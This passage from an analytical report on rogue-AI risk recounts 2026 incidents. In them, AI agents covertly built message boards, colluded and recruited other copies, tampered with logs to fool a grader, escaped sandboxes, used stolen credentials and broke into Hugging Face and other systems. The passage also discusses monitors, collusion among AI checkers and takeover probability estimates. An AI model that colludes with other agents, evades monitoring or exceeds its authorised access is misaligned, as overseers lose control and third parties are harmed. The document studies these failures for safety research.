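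The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). It had earlier extrapolated that this would happen in November 2026 (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). Only a year before the announcement, Lu (2025) had found that the best models seemed to beat the average of a human crowd but were still well behind superforecasters (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*).

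*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. It also suspects that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. In a test by the *Financial Times*, an AI forecasting US interest rates only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices.

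The objection about old forecasts is fair, and the institute acknowledges it, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same week. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where professionals still won "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support this. Copying is harder to rule out, because the bots could search the web for other people's forecasts, though they couldn't see the professionals'. If the bots did copy, that would matter for a rogue AI mainly when it had to predict something that nobody else had tried to predict.

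Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a tournament that August.

These results suggest that current models predict public events in the near future about as well as the best human forecasters. The AIs in the scenarios have much more foresight than that. The tournaments also don't test what a rogue AI would most need to know, which is how its own actions would change events. Predicting Tesla's deliveries doesn't affect them, but an agent that writes to a bank has to predict how the bank will respond to that letter. The scores don't show whether the bots will soon outperform the human forecasters or whether both are close to the limit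 of what anyone can predict about such questions.

### The overseers' own forecasts

Heninger and Johnson point out that any limit on a superintelligence also applies to anything less intelligent, including an AI's overseers. Suppose the overseers want to predict what an agent will do on the internet over the next month. Its route may depend on which of two strangers answers first or which website is down one morning, and either can change what the agent does from then on. The overseers would have this problem even if the agent were no smarter than they are. If it is smarter, Vingean uncertainty makes prediction harder still.

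Better tests may therefore give overseers less foresight than they hope. If errors grew fivefold at every step, as in pinball, a sandbox that matched the real internet ten times more closely would let overseers predict less than two steps further ahead. Nobody has measured how fast such errors grow for AI agents, and many tasks are probably far less sensitive to them. An agent booking a train ticket, for example, usually gets one whichever page it opens first.

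Overseers can watch and correct too, but a fast agent may do months of work between daily checks. Automatic monitors can check much more often, if someone has taught them what to look for.

Overseers have a clear advantage in experiments because they can run a model thousands of times before releasing it. An AI can read about past wars, frauds and coups, but it can't find out how people would respond to its own attempt without making one.

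## AI agents that found and recruited one another in 2026

Karnofsky's scenario needs hundreds of millions of AI copies to work together, which looked like its weakest step. In the spring and summer of 2026, copies of OpenAI's models began working together without permission, though there were far fewer of them and they were trying to pass tests.

### Why agents might cooperate

Groups of AI agents can fail in several ways. Agents with the same aim may get in each other's way, as when two both book a room for the same meeting. Agents with different aims may conflict, as when two buyers' agents bid a price above what either buyer wanted to pay. Agents may also cooperate well, but at the expense of someone who was relying on them not to. Researchers call this collusion, and a familiar human example is price-fixing, where shops that should compete agree to charge the same.

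Collusion worries overseers because they often use one AI to check another. Suppose two checking agents each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same harmful action one time in a hundred. If the second agent always agrees with the first, the pair still misses one in ten. If both collude with the agent they are checking, they catch nothing.

To collude, agents need a way to communicate and a reason to help one another. The reason isn't obvious, because sharing an answer takes time away from an agent's own task. People in this position often take what others share and give nothing back, so groups use contracts and reputations to discourage it. Copies of one model may not need either, because if two copies reason alike, one that decides to share can expect the other to share too. Developers also train agents to work in teams, and a habit of helping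 teammates may extend to strangers. Agents with tasks that others can help with can therefore collude without wanting power or resenting their overseers.

Google DeepMind's hundred mathematicians had a message board because the researchers gave them one. OpenAI's agents made their own.

### A note about a missing file

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and in many training tasks OpenAI had not allowed the agents to reach the internet or one another. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent needed a file of protein data that it couldn't get. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one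 and began to add their own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a common pattern in which an agent would leave a note somewhere, usually as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and realize that the two could talk. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which it let agents work in teams. The behaviour became more frequent as training went on.

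The best-documented board appeared in July, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text using only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what its models could do, and it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days.

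Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, since agents that were making progress had little reason to look for others.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reconstructed what happened next. One agent worked for hours before deciding that its flaw could not reveal the text. It had noticed signs of other agents using the same service, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent apparently didn't realize it had started this, and reasoned that many agents must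 have discovered messaging at the same time.

By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### A test they could already pass

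Within hours the agents found a way to work out the hidden text for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent found the text. But some of them had read the research paper that describes the test, which mentions a grader that does check this. The agents didn't know that OpenAI wasn't using that grader, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some also tampered with records of their own actions, in small trials meant to deceive the grader.

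The break-in grew out of that search. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at the test, which could show how the grader worked. On July 10 one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Wijk and his co-authors counted 533 agents on the board during this period, and more than 90% of them took part.

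According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and read a limited amount of other internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from running programs on one machine to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. They also broke into a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal, and stored what they had collected in someone's account at another service.

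None of this improved their scores. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them before they could submit their work. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. One of them thought the error message meant the server was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

### Coordinators, recruiters and objectors

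About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The new agent decided that it should delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the new agent.

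Some assignments were experiments that might ruin an agent's chance of finishing its own task but produce information that others could use. For these, the coordinator had several long-running agents recruit others that had little budget left. One recruiter argued that its target had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer by cheating and would fail anyway, and that the experiment might save hundreds of others.

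Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists this readiness to help among the things she got wrong before investigating. Agents rarely free-rode, and they often worked for the group even when it didn't help with their own task. This is the strongest evidence so far that copies can cooperate without contracts or reputations. But it comes only from agents that had used the board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never did.

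The agents also coordinated badly at times, duplicating one another's work, ignoring requests to pause, and impersonating one another. They were too trusting as well. One agent hesitated to run a program on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent, which had no authority either, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization.

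Some agents refused. One looked at the board, judged the activity "clearly unethical", and left. Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It raised the suggestion as an ethical concern and asked the others to approve or veto it, and another agent rejected it.

In Google DeepMind's experiment, nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about the flawed proof checker refused to use it. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, fewer than one in ten of the active agents stayed out. The models, tasks and training all differed, so we can't tell what caused the difference. In both cases, the agents that objected could argue with the others or stop taking part, but no overseer was reading what they wrote.

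### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to discover the message boards before July 19, when it finally began to stop the test.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test |
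| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashed the shared service | Staff fixed the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to stop the test, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

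The June alert is the most striking because responders had correctly worked out, two weeks before the break-in, that agents were using a message board and moving around the network, but the staff on duty did not see what this meant. In July they treated the outage as a security flaw to repair, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. The agents had a new board within days, much as one would expect from Arbital's argument about nearest unblocked strategies. OpenAI had removed one channel, but thousands of agents still had impossible tasks and the same reason to look for another.

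The agents' last success was against OpenAI itself. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. Other agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers the same day.

OpenAI had not been running its automatic monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It now says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring while investigating the incident, when it already knew what to look for. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody had stopped the test after an earlier alert in June.

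### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI set the period to investigate and agreed on seven questions with Wijk and his colleagues. The investigators, who took no payment, spent six days at its offices, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. Their remit did not include the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well the company responded, or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

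Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who points out that METR can study OpenAI's models only while OpenAI lets it, so it has to consider how much scrutiny it can apply without losing that access.

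The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long for a person to read in the time available. They therefore analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Their counts are still fairly reliable. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their data covered more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. Their account of why agents joined in is less certain, because it relies more on the AI's summaries. For May, June and late July, the public has little evidence besides OpenAI's own statements.

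### Message boards in public

While some of OpenAI's agents were writing to each other on an internal service, others were doing so on the open internet. In September, four researchers, including Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, discovered that agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming. About 18,000 posts had appeared there under some 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Many of the names referred to OpenAI. There may have been fewer agents than names, since one agent could use several.

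These agents were allowed to use the internet. Their job was to look up information on websites within a time limit, and OpenAI meant them to read pages but not write on them, as the researchers explain in a passage Clark quotes. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used it mostly to swap answers.

The first person to respond was a volunteer moderator, who took the posts for spam and deleted them on June 2. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages, they made backup copies and told each other where to look. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst in early July. Visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the wiki shortly before it stopped. The researchers took this as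 a sign that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down. If that is right, somebody at the company knew the agents had a message board almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has not said when it learned of this. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the story came out without disclosing it, and that some of them, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged a wider investigation. It confirmed the case only after the Reuters report, and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. US law did not require it to tell anyone, but the European Union's AI Act may have. The European Commission says it received a report from OpenAI but won't say when.

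Other sites soon turned up. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made almost 30 edits. It also describes text-sharing pages where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. By September 10, volunteers had linked at least 14 sites to probable agent activity. Most of these finds are small, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that many have not been independently confirmed and that most of the new sites have not been traced to a particular company.

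It is still unclear how so many agents ended up on one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they learned about it in training. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training would have made later agents more likely to go there, even if they never saw the earlier agents' messages. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check this.

### Looking up statistics

Transluce, a research lab that works on AI oversight, found hacking attempts that are harder to dismiss than those made during a hacking test, where hacking is expected. It studied tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently sent through a public web service while collecting ordinary data. When websites refused to provide the information, some agents tried to break in. Their targets included an Australian government health site, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a site that publishes public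 statistics.

The attempts were small. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes Transluce as finding few of them and "no evidence of exploitation", so headlines about agents hacking a government overstate what Transluce found. OpenAI confirmed the incidents, and Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken three months to tell his government.

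Transluce's earliest case is from March 6, two months before OpenAI's first known message board. An agent was looking for figures on drug enforcement in Thailand, and each time a simpler request failed, it tried something more elaborate. By May and June, agents were trying to get past security measures. Similar activity was still going on in mid-September, well after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards. The agents had no instructions to attack anything and acted this way because a web page wouldn't load.

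### Single agents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and the company later found a fourth case, from January. Each time, according to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic first blamed the setup more than the models. By September it had partly changed its mind, because Mythos 5 usually went ahead anyway when Anthropic reran the case with clearer signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign that any of the agents had tried to coordinate with others.

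Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5. One of its models had reached the internet through an error by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI reports that one of its models attacked a real website during another Irregular test, because the site had the same name as the fictional target. The incidents at the three companies are therefore not fully independent.

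### How the scenarios did

Writers had foreseen much of this. Like Gwern's Clippy, the agents on the German wiki had web access because their company wanted agents that could use websites. In both *AI 2027* and Gwern's story, people receive a clear warning and carry on. OpenAI's staff also received one and carried on on June 27, but they seem to have misunderstood it, while the committee in *AI 2027* understood its warning and was afraid of losing its lead.

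The message boards also gave OpenAI's agents something like the lasting memory and the gains from extra machines that Yudkowsky and Soares had to invent for Sable. The agents were not designed with either advantage, but a board that outlasted its users served as a shared memory and let separate agents pool their work and computing power. When the founder of the July board ran low on budget, its successor continued from its notes.

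Some agents began to collect access and credentials that they had no immediate use for in their own tasks but that might help the group later. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, even though the agents' final goal was as modest as a test score.

The scenarios were less accurate about the agents' character. Their AIs are usually patient, secretive and better informed than the people around them. The real agents misread the marking scheme, quarrelled, and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to find, many of them in public and under OpenAI's name. The scenarios also tend to treat all copies of a model as one mind with one plan. In July, some copies of a single model led the attack, while others obeyed orders, objected or withdrew.

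The agents also misbehaved earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. In that scenario, serious misbehaviour begins with models that are far better than people at AI research. "We undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early," Larsen told Axios. The models that broke into Hugging Face were capable hackers, but they gained nothing from the break-in because of a mistake they could have cleared up by asking their overseers one honest question.

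Nobody seems to have predicted the German wiki in particular, but the route was not especially hard to think of. OpenAI could have asked an AI model in April what kinds of website agents might be able to write on. Larsen and his colleagues asked that question when they went looking for other agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and the model's list included early wikis.

Cotra compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, and thinks it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She says another jump of this size might lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months of her late-August post. They could then recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work. A reader replied with a list of ways AIs might take power, from robots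 to biological weapons, and doubted that most of them would be available so soon.

Cotra's percentage is an impression, not a measurement, and much of what remains may be staying hidden. METR had judged in the spring that agents could start a rogue deployment but could not keep a large one going against a determined search. The July case is consistent with that judgment, since OpenAI dismantled the agents' boards and accounts within hours once it understood what they were. But it also shows that agents can keep going for weeks when nobody is searching hard for them. Cotra adds that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", because they were thinking about an automatic grader rather than people.

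### Warning shot or negligence

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It says capable agents can now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels, and do dangerous things that no human told them to do. Soares had used the same phrase in July, in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In the same article, Thickstun, the computer scientist who doubts that leading models could find anywhere else to run, was suspicious of OpenAI's motives. He said that the company needs money and that investors interpret a story about dangerous models as a story about powerful ones.

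Other experts blame the people responsible for the agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said they communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and that sandbox security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

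Much of OpenAI's own evidence supports them. The company trained the main model to persist and to work with others, then gave it impossible tasks, left its monitors off, and connected thousands of supposedly isolated agents to one service. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about, so "extremely lax" may be too harsh for the sandbox, though it seems fair for the monitoring.

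The agents did "exactly what they were trained to do" only in the sense that they did what their training had rewarded. The agent that ran to the coin's usual place did too, and that was why it failed. OpenAI had told its agents to use only one particular flaw, and some of them noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, then did it anyway. Training explains why they behaved this way, but that doesn't mean anybody wanted them to. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, argues from the other side that the problem is deeper than OpenAI's treatment of it as mostly "prosaic", a matter of better procedures.

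The disagreement over the word "rogue" is partly about whether an AI needs aims of its own to count as rogue. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that the models at both OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to stay focused on their assigned tests. One of Cotra's readers likewise thought "rogue agency" was a poor description of a system that was trying very hard to complete a task. But this report defines a rogue AI as one that acts against its overseers' intentions and outside their control, whether or not it has aims of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, at least from July 8 until OpenAI began shutting them down on July 19. Claude Opus 4.7 is a more doubtful case, because Anthropic had told it to attack a company and it attacked a real one with the same name.

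Negligence is only part of the explanation, and better isolation would not be enough to prevent all such incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if its tests had been cut off from the internet as it intended, and the attack on Hugging Face also required a connection. But the agents on the German wiki needed the internet to do their jobs, as do most of the agents that companies sell.

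## Whether a warning without a specified route can be tested

People who describe a rogue AI's route in detail will probably be wrong, because every detail has to come true. But if they warn of the danger without giving a route, critics ask what could prove them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to both complaints, since they tell a long story about an AI called Sable and also think nobody can foresee the best route available to such an AI.

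### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment in which 142 students read about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination, and joined anti-nuclear protests. The students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

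Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But this doesn't explain another experiment in the same paper, in which nobody saw both options. In July 1982, 115 people at a conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of an event in the following year. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. The other group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break at 0.47% on average, even though both events happening had to be less likely than the break alone.

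The invasion presumably raised the estimate by giving the analysts a reason for the break. A good scenario about AI can likewise make its outcome seem more probable to readers. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an outcome because one story leading to it is far-fetched. The superpowers could have broken off relations over something other than Poland. An outcome is always at least as likely as any one story that leads to it, and it may be much more likely if many stories do.

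### Ten steps or ten routes

Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and the AI has an 80% chance of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Now suppose there are ten routes, each with only a 5% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one works is about 40%.

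Routes are rarely independent, though. Clippy, U3 and Sable take different routes, but all three stories depend on an AI that wants something its overseers don't and can plan for a long time without getting caught. If nobody ever builds such an AI, all the routes fail. The table shows the effect of a shared condition like this.

| Structure | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten necessary steps at 80% each | 0.8¹⁰ | 11% |
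| Ten independent routes at 5% each | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
| Ten routes that share a condition with a 50% chance, then 10% each | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) | 33% |
| Ten routes that share a condition with a 10% chance, then 50% each | 0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) | 10% |

Any single route has a 5% chance in each of the last three rows. The total falls from 40% to 10% only because the routes overlap more. Each added route also raises the total by less than the one before. With a hundred routes, the total in the third row would still be just under 50%, because it can't exceed the chance of the shared condition.

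In the third row, overseers would lower the total from 33% to 31% by completely closing one of the ten routes, but to 16% by halving the chance of the shared condition.

Sceptics tend to think in terms of the first row, and people who warn about takeover in terms of the second. Both rows simplify, the first by assuming that an AI gives up when it fails at a step. If it could make a second, independent attempt at each step, its chance per step would be 96%, and its chance of completing all ten would be 66%. The second row treats the routes as independent, but one discovery by a security team might block several of them.

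### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the chance of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps did.

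| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
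| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's steps are general conditions, and the fifth covers every route to a takeover, including routes nobody has imagined. So a forecaster can estimate the chance of a takeover without choosing a route, and revise the estimate one condition at a time. According to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument, Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% a year later.

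Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* with a shorter version of the argument. He gave its three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the possibility that AI would take longer to arrive than he expected. He thought 77% was probably too low, partly because of what he called the multi-stage fallacy.

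Yudkowsky's standard example of this fallacy is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won. The method fails if the forecaster forgets that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. People also dislike giving any stage a probability close to 100%, and the effect of this caution compounds across stages. Lowering the probability of each of six stages from 90% to 70% reduces the final estimate from 53% to 12%.

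The third problem is that an outcome can happen without passing through the listed stages. Carlsmith asked Soares for examples, and they agreed that someone might release a dangerous system by accident. Something like this has since happened on a small scale. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the agents did their damage without anyone having found them attractive enough to deploy.

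Multiplying the probabilities can still be a valid method. Soares did it too, and the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his 77% comes mostly from the numbers they used. It is also not obvious whether to list the conditions for people losing control or the conditions for keeping it. If people keep control only when five things go right, and each has an 80% chance, then they have about a 33% chance of keeping control. Someone who starts from that list will end up more worried than Carlsmith.

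Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who studied London's death records in 1662. He found that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before turning six, and anyone with the same records could check his sums. No such records exist for AI takeovers. Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% summarize what each believes, and the steps are useful mainly for showing where they disagree.

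One disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares was about unspecified routes. Carlsmith told Soares that stories of an AI gaining a decisive advantage get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biological weapons or unlimited hacking. But he added that "things we can't think of right now" might be the biggest category. It is hard to assign a probability to this category. Machine learning systems have a long record of finding strategies that their designers missed, which is a reason not to set it at zero. However, most of that record comes from games and simulations where failure had no consequences, so it is a poor guide to how often an unforeseen plan would work in the world.

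### The charge of unfalsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it has to rule out something that people could observe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails this test. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they open by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world.)

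Barnett and his co-authors object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes many claims about superintelligent AI but no testable predictions about the systems that will come first. They don't object to the missing route. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of friendly motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could doubt anybody's motives in this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

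Yudkowsky and Soares do list some evidence that AIs have alien drives, such as Claude's blackmail and cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and all too human. That is a good point, but it is in tension with their main charge, because if the evidence favours human drives over alien ones, then evidence can count against the theory. It would be fairer to say that Yudkowsky and Soares don't give up the theory when evidence counts against it.

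A forecast can be testable without specifying a route. "Kasparov will beat Mr. G on Saturday" doesn't specify any moves, but it can be checked by Saturday night. A warning about an AI takeover is harder to test because it usually has no date, and if it comes true, there may be nobody left to record the result. It therefore has to be judged on what it implies about the years before a takeover.

Whether the warning implies anything distinctive depends on the rival view. Suppose two people both expect agents to become highly capable and often disobedient, and disagree only about whether this ends in takeover. No evidence before the end will show which of them is right, and that is as much a problem for the optimist as for the pessimist. Barnett and his co-authors avoid this problem by predicting that AI systems will pass through a long middle period in which they resemble Microsoft, which nobody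 can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect people to notice and fix problems during this period, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

The incidents of 2026 were an early test of this prediction, with mixed results. OpenAI missed several warnings about its agents' message boards, but it stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. Barnett and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. By that standard, agents breaking into other companies should now count among those risks. But the agents broke in to get a better mark on a test, which looks more like a human failing than an alien drive.

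A commenter on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand for exclusively empirical evidence. Engineers do reject bridge designs based on calculations, without waiting for a collapse, but those calculations use measured strengths of steel and concrete. Nobody has comparable measurements of what a future AI will want.

### AI as a normal technology

The main rival forecast comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that AI will transform society, but over decades, because organizations are slow to change how they work and people are cautious about new methods where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect a rogue AI to gain power unnoticed. They reasoned that a system has to prove reliable in less important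 decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that grabbed power at every opportunity would fail early.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. In the Metaculus tournament of summer 2026, the ten best bots matched a team of professionals. If the bots pull clearly ahead in the next year or two, the prediction will have failed. That would matter because a rogue AI that can foresee public events better than its overseers has an advantage Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would lack.

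Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project replied that people were not being as cautious as the essay supposed. For example, doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. Slow adoption elsewhere also gives little protection against an AI like Agent-4, which does its damage inside the company that built it. Late in 2025 the two sides wrote a joint article that narrowed the dispute. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system far more general than those that existed then, and that such a system, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. They still disagreed mostly about when, or whether, somebody would build one.

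The attack on Hugging Face raises a problem for the argument about trust. The agents took access to Hugging Face's servers during a test, without OpenAI first judging its research model reliable and granting that access. Checking a system before giving it authority is a good safeguard only if the system can't get it another way. But the harm was small and the agents were still in testing, which is roughly when faults in a normal technology ought to appear.

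### What would count as evidence

An observation supports a warning if it is more likely when the warning is right than when it is wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that agents are on course to escape human control for good. She puts the chance of a serious new incident within a year at 60% if they are and 20% if they aren't. If an incident happens, her 10% should rise to 25%. If none happens, it should fall to about 5%. She can test the warning this way without knowing how the agents would escape, as long as she chooses the 60% and 20% in advance.

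Carlsmith made such a choice in 2021, when he wrote that early agents might lie to people, break out of contained environments, get unauthorized access to resources, or manipulate their reward channels. He called these "warning shots" and said they should make us very worried. OpenAI's agents did most of this in one week of July 2026, so by his standard their behavior is strong evidence that current training methods don't reliably produce obedient agents.

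The table lists further observations. The last column gives the position in December 2026.

| Observation | Supports the warning? | So far |
|---|---|---|
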